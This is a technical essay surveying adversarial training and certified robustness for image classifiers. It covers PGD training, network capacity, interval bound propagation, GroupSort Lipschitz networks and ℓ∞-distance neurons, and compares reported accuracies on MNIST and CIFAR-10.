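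Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD solves the inner problem well enough by starting it from 100,000 random points in the balls around several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, and they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. Still, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the accuracy of their main MNIST network fell from 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.

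The protection also depends on the ε-ball. Accuracy dropped sharply just above the training radius of 0.3. Under ℓ2 PGD, the network still looked quite accurate at a radius of 4.5. But *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) lists flipping five random pixels, which has an ℓ2 length of at most 2.24, among the known weaknesses of this defense. Some of the apparent ℓ2 robustness was therefore probably due to the attack missing adversarial examples within the ball.

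### Why robustness takes more capacity

Mądry and colleagues give a geometric reason why adversarial training needs a larger network. A straight line that separates two sets of points may still cut through the squares around them, and the boundary then has to bend to avoid every square.

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has a formula. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score of the right class by ε‖w‖₁, so with labels y of +1 and −1 the worst logistic loss is

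log(1 + exp(−[y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁])).

Galloway and colleagues describe adversarial training of linear models as shifting the data relative to the loss, whereas weight decay rescales the loss. They argue that a shift of fixed size is a poor fit when examples lie at different distances from the boundary. In telling 3s from 7s, their logistic regression with weight decay had 59% error under FGSM at ε = 0.25, compared with 99% in Goodfellow and colleagues' original experiment. Its clean error was higher, at 4% compared with 1.6%.

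The formula also shows how a model with too little capacity can learn to ignore its input. Suppose the two classes are equally common and no pixel's average brightness differs between them by more than 2ε. The average of the bracketed score is then zero or negative for every w and b. Because the loss is convex, its average is at least log 2. A classifier with all weights at zero achieves this value, so no linear classifier has a lower average robust loss than one that ignores its input.

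In the example with ten perpendicular clusters, five per class, the average of each coordinate differs by 0.2 between the classes. Adversarial training of a linear classifier can therefore produce a constant classifier once ε reaches 0.1. A network with ten ReLU units of the form ReLU(2x_k − 1), one per cluster, classifies the centers correctly under any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.5.

### The capacity experiment of 2017

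Mądry and colleagues saw a similar collapse in small convolutional networks on MNIST. Their smallest network had convolutional layers with two and four filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 64 units. They made larger networks by repeatedly doubling all three numbers. They trained networks of each size on clean images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 for both attacks.

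With PGD training, the smallest networks learned to predict one fixed class, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. The adversarial loss fell as capacity grew. FGSM training failed because the networks fitted the narrow set of points that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. Extra capacity without adversarial training helped against single-step attacks, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that PGD reduced the accuracy of the ordinarily trained networks to zero at every size. It concludes that PGD training is useless for low-capacity models.

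PGD training can work in a small MLP at a radius of 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues' network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, reached 90.3% exact robust accuracy at that radius. The collapse to a constant prediction therefore can't be generalized to all small networks. It shows where one training procedure ended at one large radius. Robust weights may still have existed for the networks that collapsed, since training can easily stop at a constant prediction when most attacks succeed.

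In later experiments, the benefit of size levelled off. According to *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019), accuracy after PGD training on MNIST rose with model size and then stayed close to 100%, while on CIFAR-10 robust accuracy on the training set kept rising. In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) trained 26 small convolutional networks five times each with standard training. Performance rose with the number of parameters and then saturated, and some larger networks were less robust than smaller ones. The main measure averaged clean and robust accuracy, so part of the trend came from better clean accuracy, and the trend was weaker after dividing by clean accuracy.

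### What later work on convolutional networks changed

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, measured correctness and "stability" (a constant prediction throughout the ball) separately. Their training objective has a term for each:

clean loss + λ × (worst loss in the ball − clean loss).

Setting λ to 1 gives the objective of Mądry and colleagues, and a larger λ puts more weight on stability.

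Wu and colleagues trained WideResNet-34, a convolutional network with skip connections, on CIFAR-10 at several widths. They used TRADES, a training method that measures stability by how much the predicted probabilities change. At a fixed λ, clean accuracy rose with width, but the share of stable inputs fell steadily. A network five times the base width was slightly more robust than one ten times as wide as the base. They concluded that reusing a λ tuned on a small network reduces robustness in a wide one, and that raising λ for wider networks recovers it.

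A network can be less stable than another and still more robust, because a stable prediction can be wrong. Suppose a narrow network is stable on 70% of images, including 15% that it misclassifies, and a wide network is stable on 65%, including 7% that it misclassifies. The wide network is less stable, but its robust accuracy is 58%, compared with 55% for the narrow one. Wu and colleagues explain the loss of stability with an upper bound on sensitivity that grows with width, but a rising upper bound does not prove that sensitivity rises.

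In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied where in a network the parameters should go. They tried five depths for each of WideResNet-34's three stages of layers, testing all 125 combinations with PGD training on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Some networks with over 80 million parameters were less robust under PGD than some with 20 million, and robust accuracy among networks of about 20 million parameters differed by about six percentage points. The best network had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages and half the parameters of the standard network, which has five blocks in each stage and ranked 45th.

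Removing layers from the last stage improved robustness, while removing them from either of the first two reduced it. Reducing the last stage's width factor from 10 to 4 also helped, and gave a robust accuracy of about 54% with 17 million parameters.

Huang and colleagues support these results with a bound for fully connected networks with random weights. The expected Lipschitz constant is at most the product over layers of σ(√m + √n), where m and n are the layer's numbers of inputs and outputs and σ is the standard deviation of its weights. They read this as evidence that wider and deeper networks are more sensitive. But with He initialization, a layer with as many outputs as inputs contributes a factor of about 2.8 at any width, so the bound grows with depth but not with width.

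All of these networks were convolutional. MLPs have no stages that process an image at successively lower resolutions, so they have no exact equivalent of shrinking the last stage. The closest test would be to narrow only the last hidden layers of an adversarially trained MLP.

### Depth, width and skip connections in MLPs

*Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2023) analyzes fully connected networks with L layers of width N. It uses mean field theory, which treats the inputs to the units of a very wide random network as normally distributed. Its adversarial loss is the ordinary loss plus the largest change in the output that a perturbation in the ε-ball can cause.

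In a plain ReLU network with weight variance σ²/N, each layer multiplies the squared length of a gradient by σ²/2 on average, a factor that equals 1 under He initialization. The largest possible output change is proportional to ε(σ²/2)^(L/2), and gradient descent reduces it by shrinking the weights. Kumano and colleagues show that early in training the weight variance falls linearly with time, at a rate proportional to ε/N.

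The shrinkage makes deep plain networks hard to train. If training stalls once the squared gradient has shrunk by a factor of 10,000 on its way through the network, each layer of a five-layer network can lose 84% of its weight variance before the stall, but each layer of a 20-layer network can lose only 37%. Doubling the width halves the rate of loss, so training can run twice as long before it stalls. In experiments on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, a plain network with 20 layers of 256 units could not fit the training data, but one with 512 units per layer could. Ordinary training fitted the data at every depth and width tested.

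A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which changes the factor from σ²/2 to 1 + σ²/2. The new factor never falls below 1, however small the weights become, so networks with skip connections remain trainable.

Kumano and colleagues also estimate capacity with the Fisher–Rao norm, which measures how strongly the output depends on the weights. For a network of depth L and width N, the norm behaves like L − tL²/N after training time t, leaving out constants. Adding depth raises the initial capacity but makes it fall faster during training, and adding width slows the fall. They recommend widening a network in proportion to L² as it gets deeper.

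The theory describes only early training in very wide networks, so the paper also tests residual MLPs trained to the end, for 200 epochs. The table gives percent accuracy on MNIST under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

| Width | 5 layers | 10 layers | 15 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| 250 | 45.8 | 49.8 | 47.0 | 48.1 |
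| 500 | 79.2 | 76.5 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| 1,000 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 87.3 | 87.9 |

Width matters far more than depth here. A network with five layers of 250 units reached a robust accuracy of 45.8%, while one with 20 layers of 125 units and as many trainable parameters reached 8.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, the same two architectures reached 33.1% and 11.0%.

Part of this effect probably comes from the networks' design. A fixed random matrix converts the 784 pixels into N numbers before the first trainable layer. With N = 125, the matrix shrinks the difference between two typical images to about 40% of its original length but can stretch a well-aimed perturbation to about 140%. With N = 1,000, these figures are about 113% and 213%, so the attacker's advantage is much smaller. Tjeng and colleagues' MLP, with two fully trainable layers of 200 units, was about as robust at the same radius as the width-1,000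 networks. The table is therefore good evidence that depth cannot replace width in these residual networks, but it overstates the width an ordinary MLP needs.

A smaller and more informal study found no effect of network size. Thomas Walker, in *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Singular Learning Theory*, trained MLPs of widths 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 and depths 1 to 3 on synthetic 3 × 3 images in three classes. Half of each adversarial training batch was PGD examples with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2, and pixel values were not limited to the range from 0 to 1. Adversarial training reduced the success rate of attacks at radii of 2 and 3 by a similar amount at every network size, from roughly 100 to 35,000 parameters.

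Walker suggests that even the smallest networks may have had more parameters than the task needed. The collision argument for narrow first layers also supports this. With nine inputs, a first layer of eight units leaves at most a few directions in which an attacker can move without changing the layer's output, whereas with 784 inputs, a first layer of 125 units leaves at least 659. In the study, networks trained normally for 100 epochs and then adversarially for 50 were more robust than networks trained adversarially from the start for 100 epochs, though the extra epochs may explain the difference.

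### Training on interval bounds

Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, rather than the loss at points an attack finds. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), uses interval arithmetic to bound each class's score over the ball, then computes the usual loss from the lower bound for the right class and the upper bounds for the others.

This changes which weights training favors. At the input (2, 1), interval arithmetic guarantees the example network a score of only 2 − 4ε, because it misses that the effects of x₁ along two paths cancel. The network

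ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(−2x₂)

has the same decision boundary near the input, and its second unit stays off for every ε up to 1. Interval arithmetic gives 2 − 2ε, which certifies the full margin of 1. IBP training moves weights toward forms like this, in which few paths cancel. Melis and colleagues report that networks trained with IBP do end up with tighter intervals than networks trained in other ways.

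A network's shape also affects how much the intervals widen. If a ReLU layer has m inputs and He initialization, and half of those inputs come from units that are firmly on and the rest from units that are off, each interval becomes about 0.56√m times as wide. For m = 100, that is a factor of 5.6 per layer, or about 180 over three layers, although the length of a typical perturbation does not change. For m = 1,024, the factor is 18 per layer. Before training, the intervals are therefore much narrower in shallow networks and in networks whose units have few inputs. A unit in a 3 × 3 convolution over 16 channels has 144 inputs, far fewer than a unit in a wide MLP. Training can shrink the intervals by shrinking the weights, and practitioners often use special initializations and raise ε gradually from zero.

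Surprisingly, training on tighter linear bounds gives worse certified accuracy than training on interval bounds. Melis and colleagues cite Jovanović and others' explanation that tighter bounds make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimize. The most successful recent methods combine interval bounds with attacks. MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted average of the PGD loss and the IBP loss. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT (2026) replaces the PGD loss with one that trains the network to match, on attacked images, the probabilities that a "teacher" network gives for the clean images. The teacher has the same shape and is adversarially trained.

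The table shows certified accuracy in percent for ℓ∞ balls. The first three rows are for seven-layer convolutional ReLU networks. SortNet's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 98.26 | 93.80 | 55.99 | 35.28 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.37 | 93.90 | 64.41 | 35.41 |
| AD-CERT | 98.53 | 93.98 | 65.08 | 35.84 |
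| SortNet | 98.14 | 93.40 | 56.94 | 40.39 |

On MNIST, the newer methods improve on plain IBP by less than 0.3 percentage points. They help most on CIFAR-10 at the small radius, where IBP loses much more clean accuracy (67.5% against 79.2% for AD-CERT). Reducing the weight of the IBP loss raises clean accuracy. It also raises certified accuracy at first, but then the network suddenly becomes impossible to certify.

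A network can be robust but hard to certify. At a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, the teacher withstood AutoAttack on 98.97% of the images, slightly more than the AD-CERT network. Yet a complete verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

### Orthogonal weights and sorting

A network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design needs no verifier. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network, and a certificate follows from the scores at the original input. In ℓ∞, a perturbation of size ε changes each score by at most ε, so the gap between the top two scores shrinks by at most 2ε. In ℓ2, the whole score vector moves by at most ε, and the gap shrinks by at most √2·ε. This gives

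certified radius = gap / 2 in ℓ∞, and gap / √2 in ℓ2.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) state a weaker condition for ℓ∞ in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, that the gap exceed ε/2. This can't be right. At x = 0.3, the scores x and −x have a gap of 0.6, so the condition would certify a radius of 1, but moving x by 0.3 closes the gap.

A layer cannot stretch any vector in the ℓ2 norm if the largest singular value of its weight matrix is at most 1. But ReLU networks with this limit lose too much signal. Anil and colleagues prove that such a network must be linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. This is because a ReLU passes on the full gradient only while it is on, and a unit that is always on is linear.

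In the simplest case, a ReLU network can compute the absolute value |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two weight matrices that each have norm √2. Scaling both matrices down to norm 1 changes the output to |x|/2. A classifier that separates inputs near 0 from inputs near 1 and −1 should have its boundary at |x| = ½. The scaled network can place it there, but its score at 0 is only ¼ from the threshold, so it certifies only half of the true margin.

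Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the units into groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. With groups of two, the network can compute |x| in full:

1. The first layer outputs x/√2 and −x/√2.
2. Sorting gives −|x|/√2 and |x|/√2.
3. Output weights of −1/√2 and 1/√2 turn these into |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

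Both matrices have norm 1, and the certificate at 0 now covers the whole margin of ½.

To avoid losing signal in the linear part, they make the weight matrices orthonormal, so that all singular values equal 1. Björck and Bowie's method does this by repeatedly replacing a matrix A with A(3I − AᵀA)/2. Each round changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Two or three rounds per training step were enough, with 15 or more at the end.

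GroupSort networks with these limits can approximate any function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) reports that larger groups make the networks more expressive. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) applies the same approach to convolutions.

### Units that measure ℓ∞ distance

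Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, abandon the weighted sum altogether. Each of their units computes

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between any input and the corresponding weight, plus a bias. By the triangle inequality, moving x by ε changes this distance by at most ε. Every output of a layer therefore changes by at most ε, which means that the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation cannot grow from layer to layer. The unit is already nonlinear and needs no activation function.

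In the ten-cluster example, a single layer with one such unit per center is as robust in ℓ∞ as any classifier can be. If each cluster's score is the negative of the distance to its center, then at any center that cluster scores 0 and the others score −1. This gap of 1 certifies a radius of ½, which is half the separation between centers.

Networks of these units only d + 2 wide can approximate any function with an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but they are difficult to train. The gradient of an ℓ∞ distance is nonzero only for the weight farthest from its input, so ordinary gradient descent changed fewer than 1% of the parameters in an epoch. Zhang and colleagues therefore start with the ℓ8 distance, gradually raise the exponent to 1,000, and finish with ℓ∞. With an exponent of 8, a weight half as far from its input as the farthest one receives 0.8% as much gradient. Deeper networks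 reached lower training accuracy than shallow ones until the researchers initialized the extra layers to copy their inputs.

The best version uses these layers to extract features and an ordinary MLP with one hidden layer of 512 tanh units to classify them. Because a perturbation within the ε-ball changes each feature by at most ε, interval bounds have to be computed only for the MLP. The table gives the percent accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report for ℓ∞ balls.

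| Data and radius | Network | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | GroupSort | 97.0 | 34.0 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | ReLU with IBP training | 97.9 | 93.2 | 91.8 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | ℓ∞-distance | 98.5 | 94.7 | 92.6 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | ℓ∞-distance and MLP | 98.6 | 95.3 | 93.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | ℓ∞-distance | 87.9 | 79.6 | 77.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ℓ∞-distance | 56.8 | 37.5 | 33.3 |
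| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ℓ∞-distance and MLP | 50.8 | 37.1 | 35.4 |

The ℓ∞-distance networks are fully connected and need no attacks during training. On MNIST, their accuracy under PGD is only about two percentage points above their certified accuracy, so their true robust accuracy is known within a narrow range. However, they aren't small, since the MNIST network has four hidden layers of 5,120 units and about 83 million weights, more than a thousand times as many as a 784-100-10 network.

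### Why a layer suits one norm and not another

An ℓ2 certificate from orthogonal layers guarantees little robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations. To cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 on MNIST, it would need an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. A typical MNIST image has an ℓ2 length of about 9, and because pixel values are never negative, two such images are at most about 13 apart. Their ℓ2 balls of radius 8.4 therefore overlap, so no training method could certify both images at that radius if their labels differ.

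The GroupSort network in the table avoids this conversion by limiting the layers in ℓ∞ directly: the absolute values of each unit's weights may add up to at most 1. Each unit then computes a signed weighted average of its inputs, which can shrink differences between them. If two images differ by 1 in one of ten equally weighted pixels and agree in the rest, the unit's output differs by 0.1, while their ℓ∞ distance is 1. Certifying a radius of 0.3 requires the highest final score to exceed every other score by more than 0.6.

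A GroupSort network with enough units could reproduce an ℓ∞-distance unit exactly, using units that each put all their weight on one pixel and sorting to find the largest difference. The certified accuracy of 2.0% is therefore due to the network's size and the weights found in training, not a limit of sorting. The comparison is also uneven because the ℓ∞-distance network performed about 28 times as many operations per image.

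Distance units do not work for norms other than ℓ∞. In a layer of m units that each measure ℓ2 distance, a perturbation of length ε can change every output by up to ε. The output vector can therefore move by up to ε√m, or about 72ε for 5,120 units, and each further layer multiplies this bound by the square root of its own width. With ℓ1 distances, the output of a single layer can move by as much as mε. Only ℓ∞ avoids this growth, because it measures a vector of changes by the largest one.

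An ℓ∞-distance network's certificate at a radius of 0.3 also holds in ℓ2, but only up to the same radius. That is small for ℓ2, since fooling even the ordinarily trained MLPs of Szegedy and colleagues took ℓ2 changes averaging about 1.6.
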